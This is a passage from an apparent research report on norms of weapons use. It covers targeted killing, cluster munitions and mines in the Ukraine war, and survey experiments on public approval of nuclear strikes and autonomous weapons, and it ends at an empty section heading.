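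Twenty years later the ban was intact and no army was known to have fielded such a laser in battle, so this case can't show whether use by a widely supported country would have weakened the objection. Advocates of early rules on autonomous weapons often cite the laser ban, but governments had also banned gas shells before anyone developed them, and that earlier ban didn't prevent the gas attacks of 1915.

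### Targeted killing before 2002

Targeted killing is a state's deliberate killing of a particular person who is not in its custody, usually someone it regards as a terrorist. Unlike gas, it is a practice rather than a weapon, and armed forces have carried it out with commandos, bombs and helicopters as well as drones. Objections to it come from several bodies of law. A killing on another country's territory can violate that country's sovereignty, and a killing outside an armed conflict can violate the victim's human rights. The laws of war forbid killing by treachery.

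In the mid-1970s a US Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, described American involvement in plots against foreign leaders including Fidel Castro and Patrice Lumumba. President Gerald Ford then issued an order banning assassination. In *The Intertextuality of Global Norms*, Großklaus (2018) reads that order as covering only state leaders, which later left room to argue that it did not protect suspected terrorists.

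Israel had killed opponents abroad for years. In April 1988 its commandos shot Khalil al-Wazir, a senior Palestinian leader also known as Abu Jihad, at his home in Tunis. The UN Security Council condemned the raid by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The Council called the killing an "assassination" in the resolution's preamble, but its condemnation was of the aggression against Tunisia's sovereignty and territory. According to Großklaus, Western delegates avoided the word and objected to the violation of Tunisia's territory without discussing how Israel had killed al-Wazir.

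After the second Palestinian uprising began in September 2000, Israel made targeted killing an open policy and used it often. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem documented 17 such killings in June, July and August 2001, according to MERIP's *Israel, the US and Targeted Killings* (2003). The use of American-made Apache helicopters in some of them drew further criticism of the United States.

American officials objected clearly and often to Israel's targeted killings. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, called the policy "not right" and said Washington had opposed it publicly and privately, according to Al Bawaba's *US Reiterates Opposition to 'Targeted Killings' by Israel* (2001). The American ambassador, Martin Indyk, told Israeli television that month, "They are extrajudicial killings, and we do not support that," according to a later account by the Jerusalem Center for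 Public Affairs. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said the policy violated international law, "in particular human rights law," according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Israeli Government to Cease ‘Targeted Assassinations’* (2001).

The administration was not entirely united, even before the September 11 attacks. Vice President Dick Cheney told Fox News that summer that Israel might have "some justification" if the killings prevented attacks, according to the Jewish news agency JTA. The State Department was still criticizing Israel in October 2001, and JTA's *U.S. Gov't Called Hypocritical for Blasting Israel's War on Terror* reported accusations of hypocrisy.

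### The strike in Yemen and the countries that followed

In November 2002 the United States killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen with a missile from a drone. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, calls this the first known use of an armed, networked drone for such a killing and "a dangerous precedent." Yemen's government had cooperated, which weakened any complaint that the strike violated the country's sovereignty, but Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh, still called it a summary execution. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said American policy on Israel's targeted killings had not changed.

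The United States was therefore defending its own use of a practice it still criticized when Israel used it. It most likely changed its position because it now felt threatened in the same way, so the change is little evidence of whether sympathy for a user produces acceptance. Its votes in the Security Council provide a slightly better comparison. It abstained when the Council voted on the killing of al-Wazir in 1988, but in March 2004 it vetoed a resolution condemning Israel's killing of Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. It said it vetoed the draft because the text did not condemn Hamas, and it has vetoed many other resolutions critical of Israel, so the two votes are only weak evidence that it had become more tolerant of the practice.

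As the program grew, American and Israeli lawyers argued that a state could use force in self-defense against an armed group abroad, and that a threat could be "imminent" even if nobody knew when an attack would come. They also argued that the armed conflict extended beyond recognized battlefields, which would make members of the group lawful targets elsewhere. In March 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder argued that the government could lawfully kill an American citizen abroad if that person was a senior al-Qaeda leader who posed an imminent threat and could not feasibly be captured.

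The Intercept (2018) reported that the Obama administration's Justice Department had cited legal arguments developed in the Israeli military's international law department. Daniel Reisner, a former head of that department, described its approach to Haaretz in 2009, saying that "if you do something for long enough, the world will accept it" and that "international law progresses through violations."

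Reisner's remark supports the claim that use can change a norm, though he was not a neutral observer. Israel's case is a poor example of first use by a widely supported country, because Israel met broad criticism, including from its closest ally. By his account, persistence mattered more than popularity. But persistence probably would not have been enough without the United States, which by 2018 had carried out at least 850 targeted killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The Intercept, using figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, estimated that these killed 4,100 to 6,200 people, including 600 to 1,250 civilians.

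Other countries adopted parts of the practice. In August 2015, Britain used a drone to kill one of its own citizens, Reyaad Khan, in Syria, before Parliament had approved any military campaign there. Britain told the Security Council that it had acted in defense of itself and Iraq. This justification resembled the American one, but Britain based it on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, not on what the United States had done. Even a government that had learned from the American example would be expected to do this, because an ally's conduct is not a legal argument. By the end of 2016, Pakistan, Nigeria and Turkey had also killed militants with armed drones, mostly on their own territory, where strikes do not raise the question of another state's sovereignty.

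French and American drone strikes in Africa allow a more direct comparison of how people react to different users. Since 2019, both countries have carried out strikes there with the same type of drone against the same threat, and both have killed civilians. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* found that the French strikes received 60 percent less media coverage, and that some observers described them as necessary for regional security while others criticized American strikes for harming Africans. So the user's identity, or something associated with it, may affect criticism. The article suggests that differences in how and why the two countries used drones may explain the gap. France also had a much shorter record of drone strikes to criticize. The comparison concerns press coverage and public comment, while the claim is mainly about governments.

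A widely supported country can also lose the consent that made its strikes easier to accept. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have welcomed American strikes in 2004 but later withdrew his consent, according to the same article. The Obama administration expanded the program anyway. The public anger that followed did not end the strikes, but it pushed the administration to require "near" certainty that a strike would kill no civilians.

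### New norm or old friction

Scholars who think the American campaign changed the norm can point to how governments now justify such killings. In *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta describe how bureaucracies made killing routine and lawyers made it look legitimate. Once other states had not objected to those legal arguments, governments could extend them to new targets and eventually stop offering them.

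Their examples follow that sequence. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, it first claimed self-defense and then said he had "American blood on his hands." France, Germany and Britain issued a joint statement about regional stability that did not mention the killing. In 2022, twenty years after the Yemen strike, the Biden administration announced the death of al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, with the words "justice has been delivered" and made no legal case. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and took credit for it, the first time either state had directly killed a sitting head of state.

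Duroy and Trenta do not conclude that the norm against assassination has disappeared. The law still prohibits killing officials outside armed conflict, and many governments denounce assassination when they see themselves as the victims. Whether Khamenei's killing took place within an armed conflict is disputed. Their main argument is that debate has shifted from whether a killing is legal to whether the target deserved it. Sympathy, or its absence, matters here too, but it concerns the person killed rather than the country responsible. The European governments that said so little about Soleimani's killing had serious disagreements with the Trump administration, so their silence may reflect dislike of Soleimani or dependence on Washington more than any sympathy for the US government.

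Großklaus agrees that targeted killing has become more normal but thinks the change, which he calls "friction, not erosion," began much earlier. In his account, the norm against assassination was originally based on both a liberal objection to treacherous and uncivilized killing and the protection that sovereignty gave to rulers and their representatives. During the Cold War, states increasingly relied on sovereignty. Extradition treaties, for example, let governments shelter people accused of political murders but often made an exception for those who had attacked a head of state, which put more weight on the victim's office than on the method of killing.

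By 1988 the Security Council treated al-Wazir's death mainly as a violation of Tunisian sovereignty. A norm based on sovereignty gave little protection to suspected terrorists, who represented no state. When the United States began its campaign, it could also invoke liberal values by saying that precise strikes spared civilians. On this view, the attacks of 2001 and the arrival of drones made the practice more common but did not cause the change. Some of the earlier silence had nothing to do with sympathy for the user. Großklaus notes that several postcolonial governments had come out of movements that used assassination themselves.

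His account is a good reason not to date every change from the first famous use. But he seems to date the loss of the liberal objection too early. In 2001, little more than a year before the Yemen strike, Annan invoked human rights law and Indyk called the killings extrajudicial. Both objected to the killing itself. Some of the older norm therefore remained for the American campaign to weaken, though the norm's earlier decline may have made this easier.

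### Comparing the outcomes

The table shows each user's approximate standing abroad when it began using the weapon. The military results of targeted killing are disputed. Großklaus describes the American killing of terrorist leaders as "ineffective but influential." If this is right, it would count against the theory that armies copy only what works.

| Weapon or practice | User | Standing abroad | Military result | About twenty years later |
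|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Germany, 1915 | Low | Local gains, no breakthrough | Treaty ban in force; Italy broke it in Ethiopia |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare | Germany, 1915 | Low | Heavy damage, but helped bring in the United States | Naval powers restated the rule |
| Unrestricted submarine warfare | United States, 1941 | High among its allies | Very effective | Rule in force on paper, hardly tested |
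| Atomic bombs | United States, 1945 | High among its allies | Japan surrendered | No further use; strong stigma |
| Blinding lasers | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1995 ban intact |
| Open targeted killing | Israel, from 2000 | Low on this issue | Disputed | Its main critic and several others had adopted it |
| Targeted killing by drone | United States, 2002 | High after the 2001 attacks | Disputed | Several users; Washington offered less legal argument |

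A popular first user was clearly not enough to make a weapon acceptable, since nuclear weapons had one and did not become ordinary. The first user also did not have to be popular, since targeted killing spread from a country whose policy most governments criticized. The cases are still consistent with a weaker claim, that adoption by a powerful and well-liked state helps a practice survive the criticism it drew when a less popular state used it. Targeted killing fits this claim best, but it is a single case, and American power could explain the outcome even if American popularity played no part.

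The selection of cases adds to the uncertainty. Großklaus criticizes research on declining norms for choosing cases in which a norm had already declined, which leaves out the cases where nothing changed. Looking only at famous weapons creates a similar problem. Historians would have had less reason to write about a questionable weapon that armies adopted if nobody objected for long, so contested weapons may become accepted more often than these examples suggest.

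Sympathy is also hard to separate from the other advantages that popular users tend to have. The countries most sympathetic to the United States in 2002 included allies that relied on it for protection and intelligence, so they would have had reason to stay quiet even if they disliked its methods. Success can also create goodwill afterward, and victors choose which conduct to prosecute, so diplomats might have written a different rule on gas if Germany had won the First World War.

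Retaliation also makes these cases harder to interpret. Britain used gas in response to Germany's use of it, and the United States began unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan just after Japan attacked it. People may excuse retaliation more readily than first use, whichever country is responsible, and a country defending itself against invasion tends to have both public sympathy and this excuse. Cluster munitions in Ukraine allow a somewhat better comparison, because Russia and Ukraine have both used them in the same war.

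## Cluster munitions and landmines in the war in Ukraine

Many of Ukraine's supporters have renounced cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines by treaty, and monitors have found that Ukraine uses both. These cases show how its supporters respond when a clear rule already exists, which is not the case for autonomous weapons.

### What the two treaties ban

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters between ten and several hundred small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some don't explode on landing and can kill people who disturb them years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. It has 112 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). They include France, Germany, Japan and Britain, but Ukraine, Russia and the United States never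 joined.

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa, promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer such mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine is a member, while Russia and the United States are not. Abramson explains in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) that the treaty has no provision for suspension and that a country at war can't withdraw. Ukraine could therefore accept cluster munitions without breaking a treaty, but not antipersonnel mines.

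### The cluster munition transfer of July 2023

Russia used cluster munitions repeatedly after it invaded in February 2022. One attack that April killed at least 58 civilians in Kramatorsk, according to Common Dreams. Reuters' *Ukraine war brings surge in global use of cluster bombs* (2023) reports that recorded deaths and injuries from cluster munitions worldwide rose eightfold in 2022 to more than 1,000, mostly because of the war in Ukraine, particularly Russia's use of the weapons.

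Ukraine also used cluster munitions, but on a smaller scale. Verdict's *Cluster Mine Transfer* (2023), a legal commentary, attributes this to limited supply rather than restraint, and notes that Ukraine's use received little publicity. It also reports that Turkey had already sent Ukraine some. Ukraine had therefore both used cluster munitions and received them from abroad before the American shipment made its use widely known.

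The United States had left cluster munitions out of its first 41 aid packages to Ukraine. On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send artillery shells containing them, a decision President Biden called difficult. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells during a counteroffensive, and its allies could not make enough. The German security researcher Frank Sauer said in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Black and White* (2023) that data from the Vietnam War suggested cluster munitions were about eight times as lethal as ordinary shells.

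Much of the argument was about the dud rate, the share of submunitions that fail to explode. The Biden administration put it at 2.35 percent for the shells it was sending. In *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2023), Will Wright, a researcher at Ruhr University Bochum, cited a New York Times report of a rate near 15 percent. American law bars exports of cluster munitions with a rate above 1 percent, though the president can waive the limit. Wright expected the United States to send more than 100,000 shells, each containing dozens of submunitions. At 70 submunitions per shell, 100,000 shells would leave about 165,000 duds at the official rate and about a million at 15 percent. Older Soviet-made cluster munitions can have dud rates as high as 40 percent.

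Zając's *Cluster Munitions for Ukraine*, a philosophical defense of the decision, reports that Ukraine gave Washington written assurances that it would use the weapons only on its own territory. Ukraine also said it would record where it used them so that clearance teams could prioritize those places. Although the promises answered two common objections, since the duds would not endanger another country's civilians and Ukrainians would have a better idea of where to look for them, they did not reduce the number of duds.

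Some treaty members criticized the decision, though Wright noted that the criticism was sometimes indirect. Amnesty International was blunter, saying in *Ukraine* (2023) that the transfer undermined efforts to protect civilians. By October 2023 the treaty's members had condemned all use of cluster munitions, which covered both Ukraine's use and Russia's. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) still condemns use by any actor. The shipments continued despite the criticism, and the United States announced at least seven between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025).

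Both members and non-members of the treaty condemned Russia's use more plainly than Ukraine's, according to Verdict. This fits the idea that governments criticize a widely supported user less, but the two armies also behaved differently. Russia shelled cities and targeted civilians with munitions that had high dud rates, while Ukraine promised precautions on its own land. Governments might have criticized Russia more even if they hadn't known who was fighting.

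### Mines and Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

In November 2024 the Biden administration said it would also send Ukraine antipersonnel mines, as a "limited exception" to its own policy. The decision broke a 32-year American moratorium on exporting them, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by campaigners for the ban. Treaty members meeting in Cambodia at the time called the decision the biggest blow yet to the treaty and said Ukraine would be in "direct violation" if it received the mines, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, called them "very important" for stopping Russian attacks.

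In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the operation of the Mine Ban Treaty. According to UN News (2025), Ukraine argued that a country fighting an international armed conflict may suspend some of its obligations. UN News also reported signs that Ukraine had laid new mines in 2024 and 2025, apparently including some dropped by drones.

Several governments friendly to Ukraine objected to its suspension of the mine ban treaty. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that sent formal objections to the UN secretary-general, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. All six had voted to condemn Russia's invasion in March 2022. Mine Action Review, a project that tracks mine clearance, told treaty members that there was "justifiably, a huge amount of goodwill" toward Ukraine but that the suspension was illegal.

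Members adopted that legal position in Geneva in December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend. They affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to "further engage" within it. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), they also named Ukraine and Greece as countries that had failed in their duty to destroy stockpiled mines.

The objections are evidence against a strong version of the claim, because sympathy did not keep Ukraine's friends quiet. However, they mainly objected to the legal maneuver of suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, which they could not easily ignore without weakening the treaty for everyone. The Dutch peace organization PAX warned in its *Joint statement on Ukraine's unlawful suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty* that accepting the suspension would set a dangerous precedent for humanitarian law in any war. Governments had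 been less direct about Ukraine's cluster munitions, which broke no treaty commitment, so they may also feel less need to speak up about other weapons that no treaty covers. Foreign support for Ukraine had also fallen between 2023 and 2025, so the treaty may not be the only reason they responded more firmly to the suspension.

### Why five countries left

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025. It was the first country to leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2025). At least 47 countries condemned the decision, although the treaty allows withdrawal and Lithuania had not used the weapon. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, called it "regrettable" even though Russia's war had changed Europe's security, according to Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania withdraws from Convention on Cluster Munitions*. Treaty members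 were willing to criticize a friendly democracy for weakening the treaty itself.

Later that month ministers from Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. The five countries deposited their withdrawals between 27 June and 20 August 2025, each starting a six-month waiting period. The withdrawals took effect by the end of December for the three Baltic states, in early 2026 for Finland, and on 20 February 2026 for Poland.

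All five attributed their decisions to the threat from Russia. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), they cited the "security situation in our region." When Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, it similarly said it wanted to keep the full range of defensive weapons available, according to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute. None of these explanations relies on Ukraine's use of either weapon.

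Geography also suggests that fear of Russia mattered more than Ukraine's example. All the countries that left are close to Russia, whereas Ukraine has sympathizers on every continent. However, Norway also borders Russia, and it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension.

Ukraine's experience could still have influenced the five governments without appearing in their official reasons. They strongly support Ukraine and follow the war closely, and few governments would cite another country's breach of a treaty as their reason for leaving it. But they could have learned from Russia that mines are effective. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of antipersonnel mines has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage." If that persuaded the five governments, they were following an unpopular country's successful use of the weapon.

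According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, the governments were mostly trying to show that they would do everything possible to defend themselves, so the military benefit may not have been their main aim. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, which suggests that their aim was not only symbolic.

### Did the transfer damage the norm?

Verdict's argument that the transfer was harmful resembles the claim about sympathetic first use. Verdict says that before 2023 most users of cluster munitions were pariah states that nobody expected to show restraint, while the United States and Israel held back even though they considered the weapons legal. In its view, Russia's use showed why the norm was needed and so did not undo it. A desperate and sympathetic country sets a more dangerous example, because other governments can also say that they are short of shells or repelling an invader,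 and once a few such excuses succeed, weaker ones may follow. The division between pariahs and democracies was less clear than this suggests, though, since Verdict's own list of earlier users includes Saudi Arabia, an American partner.

Wright doubted that non-members had ever accepted the norm. He reasoned that countries that disagreed with the ban too much to join the treaty surely did not think they were doing something wrong. A German officer had told him privately that he would respect his country's treaty commitments but that firing cluster munitions at armored vehicles away from cities would, in theory, be morally appropriate. Wright thought the treaty banned conduct that many soldiers considered proper.

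This is hard to reconcile with Washington's reluctance. Countries that had refused a legal ban on cluster munitions still acted as though the weapon was shameful. No American company had made cluster munitions since 2016, and one had dropped a contract that only involved testing how long existing stocks would last, according to World Politics Review. Even Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, denied that his forces had used cluster munitions in Ukraine before the American transfer, Arms Control Today reported.

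Elvira Rosert, who has written a book on the norm against cluster munitions, thought the debate might even strengthen the norm. She told Völkerrechtsblog that neither Washington nor Kyiv had disputed the reasons for the ban, and that both had treated the weapons as a last resort. Norms tend to survive this kind of dispute, which is about how they apply. She called her view an educated guess and admitted that wishful thinking might have influenced it.

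Zając argued that critics should judge a country fighting for its survival differently from the country attacking it. He reasoned that Ukraine's use of these weapons would mainly endanger the people its army was trying to free, which gave its commanders a reason to be careful. His argument was about ethics, but the laws of war set the same limits for both sides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) rejects any such distinction for mines and wants their use condemned "by anyone, anywhere and under any circumstances."

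Most governments at war say they are defending themselves, so others could easily borrow Zając's general argument. The details of Ukraine's case are harder to copy, since few countries can say they are using old shells on their own occupied land because they have almost run out of ordinary ones. Zając also expected the transfers to be temporary and thought they could hardly cause a global resurgence, because the United States had planned to destroy the shells anyway.

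Thailand has since used cluster munitions in Cambodia, during a border conflict in 2025, and Iran fired them at Israel repeatedly in 2026. Ukraine's justification would not have applied to either case because both countries used the weapons on another country's territory, and Human Rights Watch gives no indication that either government cited Ukraine. *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (The National, 2026) reports that monitors could not verify allegations that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran.

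The norm has held up better among treaty members. Monitors have not confirmed any use of cluster munitions by a member since governments adopted the convention in 2008. Lithuania is the only country to have left the convention, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Norwegian People's Aid's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) noted that Lebanon joined the Mine Ban Treaty during a conflict on its own territory. That treaty still had 162 members in November 2026, after the five withdrawals.

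The clearest change was in American policy. In December 2025, 138 countries, including 25 that don't belong to the cluster munition treaty, backed the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that the United States voted against the resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also rescinded Biden's limits on where American forces could use antipersonnel mines. The United States had already signed a three-year contract to obtain new cluster munitions from Israel. The transfers to Ukraine may have made these steps easier, but the change of administration is a simpler explanation, since American policy on mines has gone back and forth between presidents for decades.

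The transfers also lasted longer than Zając expected. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. Private companies from Turkey, Bulgaria and the United States would deliver them, although Bulgaria belongs to the treaty that bans members from transferring these weapons.

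## Survey experiments on who uses a weapon and whether people approve

Ukraine's use of cluster munitions may have drawn milder criticism than Russia's because of who used them or because of how they were used. A survey experiment can separate the two explanations. Researchers write several versions of a news story that differ in a single detail, such as which country carried out an attack, and a computer randomly assigns each person one version to read. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar on average in age, politics and other traits. When one group approves of the attack more than another, the changed detail is the likely reason.

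Survey respondents judge an imagined event after reading about it for a minute or two, so they might react differently to a real war.

### Nuclear strikes by friends and rivals

The closest tests of whether people judge a friendly user more leniently are experiments about nuclear weapons. Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University ran four of them in 2021 and reported them in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (International Security, 2024). He reused scenarios from earlier studies that had asked Americans about nuclear strikes by the United States, but changed the attacker.

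About 800 Americans read a news story about a nuclear strike that hit an underground Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory and unintentionally killed 1,000 civilians. The attacker varied between the United States, France, Russia and Pakistan, but the consequences were the same in every version. More than 650 people in India read a similar story with India, the United States or Pakistan as the attacker. In a separate scenario, about 900 Americans read about a US or Israeli plan to make Iran surrender by deliberately killing 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon.

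| Respondents and target | Approve if own government attacks | If an ally or partner attacks | If another country attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, Islamic State laboratory | 53.8% | France 54.3% | Russia about 40%, Pakistan about 44% |
| Indians, Islamic State laboratory | 55.7% | United States 54.5% | Pakistan about 37% |
| Americans, Iranian city | 53.7% | Israel 48.9% | Not tested |

Americans approved of a French strike as readily as an American one, and Indians made almost no distinction between Indian and American strikes. Approval was slightly lower for an Israeli strike than for an American one, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Russian and Pakistani strikes did clearly worse, with Americans 10 to 15 percentage points less likely to approve of them and about 9 to 12 points less likely to call them ethical.

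Military success can't explain these gaps, because the strike achieved the same thing whoever launched it. But the effect is modest compared with the differences in the countries' popularity. In Gallup polls that Schwartz cites, 87 percent of Americans viewed France favorably, against 22 percent for Russia and 21 percent for Pakistan.

Schwartz's explanation is that people count allies and partners as part of their own group and see violence that protects the group as moral. Before running the experiments, he registered a prediction that people would judge allies more harshly than their own government, and he discloses in a footnote that the published hypothesis is the opposite. His other registered prediction, which is the one relevant to first use by a widely supported country, was that people would judge rivals most harshly, and it held.

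The study has other limits. Only about 200 people read each version, so it could have missed a real gap of several points between France and the United States. None of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Schwartz expects that support would be lower if they could. He also can't say why people favor allies, who tend to share interests and a form of government with the respondent's country.

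The friendly countries in Schwartz's study were friends of the respondents' own country, which is different from having wide international support. Ukraine is a partner of the countries that arm it, but Schwartz's theory gives little reason to expect leniency toward Ukraine in neutral countries, even those whose governments voted to condemn the invasion.

### Forgiving the country or forgiving the weapon

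Schwartz's remaining experiment helps test whether people approve of a friendly country's nuclear strike simply because they approve of most things it does. More than 900 Americans read a version of the laboratory story in which either the United States or Russia attacked, using either nuclear or conventional weapons.

| Attacker | Approve of conventional strike | Approve of nuclear strike | Approval lost by using a nuclear weapon |
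|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.8% | 62.9% | About 10 points |
| Russia | About 49% | About 47% | About 2 points |

Americans preferred American force to Russian force whichever weapon was involved, but the United States lost more approval than Russia by going nuclear. It should have lost less if sympathy made people more tolerant of the contested weapon itself, so the result doesn't support that idea. Nor does it show that people hold their own side to a higher standard, because the difference is well within what chance could produce and Russia had less approval to lose.

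That general preference could still protect a friendly user. Using a nuclear weapon lowered approval of a U.S. strike, but a majority still approved, while a Russian strike with conventional bombs did not get majority approval. A government deciding whether to criticize a friend may care more about overall approval than about how much the choice of weapon reduced it. However, the experiment compared a rival with the respondents' own country, so nobody yet knows whether people would judge an ally the same way.

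A country's name may also lead people to make assumptions about how it fights. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, which compared press coverage of French and American strikes, avoided this in its experiment by calling the attacker Country A. In March 2021, 555 Americans read that Country A had killed a terrorist and one civilian with a drone. Their average rating of the strike's moral legitimacy across the experimental groups was 6.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. The rating was nearly a point higher when Country A used drones only as a battlefield tactic and let its allies approve strikes than when it acted without consulting anyone.

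Respondents may assume that allies had a say in a French strike but not in a Russian one, so some of the apparent sympathy for France could reflect assumptions about its conduct. The sample was younger, better educated and whiter than the American public, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Opinions also depend on the weapon. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an attack at once and estimates how much each affects people's choices. Expected civilian casualties mattered most, and effectiveness also mattered. Even when both were equal, people preferred cyberattacks, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often chose a strike with a more acceptable weapon over one that was more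 effective or would kill fewer people.

This counts against the view that people accept whatever works. It also suggests that a new weapon's reputation may depend on which familiar weapon people compare it to. Autonomous weapons were not on the list, and people could plausibly judge them much like precise conventional strikes or much like the weapons they find horrifying.

### What changes opinions about autonomous weapons

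Research on public opinion about autonomous weapons began with simple polls. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, she reported that 55 percent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, with nearly 40 percent of all respondents strongly opposed, and that 53 percent supported the new campaign for a ban. Her *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) added that active-duty troops were the most opposed of all, which counts against the expectation that soldiers would welcome the technology because it would protect them.

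Michael Horowitz doubted that public opposition to autonomous weapons was fixed. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he gave people scenarios instead of a general question, and opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons offered a greater military advantage than the alternatives. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he warned that many people know so little about the subject that they may be making up an opinion on the spot.

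*Algorithmic Aversion*, a 2023 article by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, shows that opinions can shift quickly. In June 2022 the researchers asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could send a drone with a human pilot or one that chose its own target. When the scenario gave no information about errors, only 7 percent preferred the autonomous drone.

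Other groups read how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous drone. Telling them that the piloted drone was modestly riskier raised those odds another tenfold. A tenfold increase in odds is enough to take a group from 13 percent support to about 60 percent. Increasing the piloted drone's risk beyond that had little further effect. Adding that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not increase support for the autonomous drone.

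Many people seem to have assumed that a machine would make more mistakes. In a separate survey, 300 Americans estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at, on average, about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. A country that used autonomous weapons and convincingly showed that they rarely hit civilians might therefore win over much of the public, whether or not people liked the country. But some resistance would remain, because even people who thought the risks were equal tended to prefer the human pilot.

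For *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf and the same colleagues, joined by Anja Dahlmann, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about targeting errors had similar effects in all four countries, while overall support was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

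That last result suggests that support for using autonomous weapons against an invader is not much lower than support for using them against terrorists, the enemy in most earlier experiments. It doesn't show whether sympathy for the country using the weapon affects approval, because the experiment varied the target instead. Both enemies were also unsympathetic, so the result can't show whether people would object more if the target were a country they liked.

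An enemy's weapons may affect public approval of military AI more than a friendly country's do. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites a 2018 poll in which 30 percent of Americans supported developing AI for warfare, but 45 percent did if adversaries were developing it. This suggests that news of Russian autonomous drones could make people in NATO countries more willing to have their own, even without Ukraine's good reputation.

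### Opinion in nine countries in 2026

Polls before Russia's full-scale invasion showed that opposition to autonomous weapons was common and, if anything, growing. Ipsos found 56 percent opposed in 2017 and 61 percent in 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019). In December 2020, Ipsos found 62 percent opposed and 21 percent in favor across 28 countries, as Human Rights Watch reported the following February. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, commissioned the 2020 poll.

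For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The survey, conducted in January 2026, covered uses ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system had the lowest average score in every country, but its score fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

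The two surveys can't show whether the war in Ukraine has softened opinion since 2020, because they covered different countries and asked different questions. People may accept a system that defends against enemy units while still opposing "killer robots" in general. To measure a change, a pollster would have to repeat the 2020 question in the same countries.

The survey offers some indirect evidence on whether feelings about other countries matter. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive of military AI. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were more supportive. These links are weak. In the first four countries, support was only about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale among people with no trust in Russia than among those with complete trust. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this analysis,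 and a survey taken at one moment can't show what caused what.

Believing that AI benefits society predicted support much better than anything about foreign policy did. Greater willingness to use military force was also a better predictor, but by a smaller margin. Principled opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions barely predicted views of military AI in general, but it did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system. If these patterns hold, a good experience with a chatbot might do more than Ukraine's example to make military AI seem normal. However, the survey didn't specify which country was using the AI or measure how people felt about Ukraine.

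### Whether an ally's example changes what people expect at home

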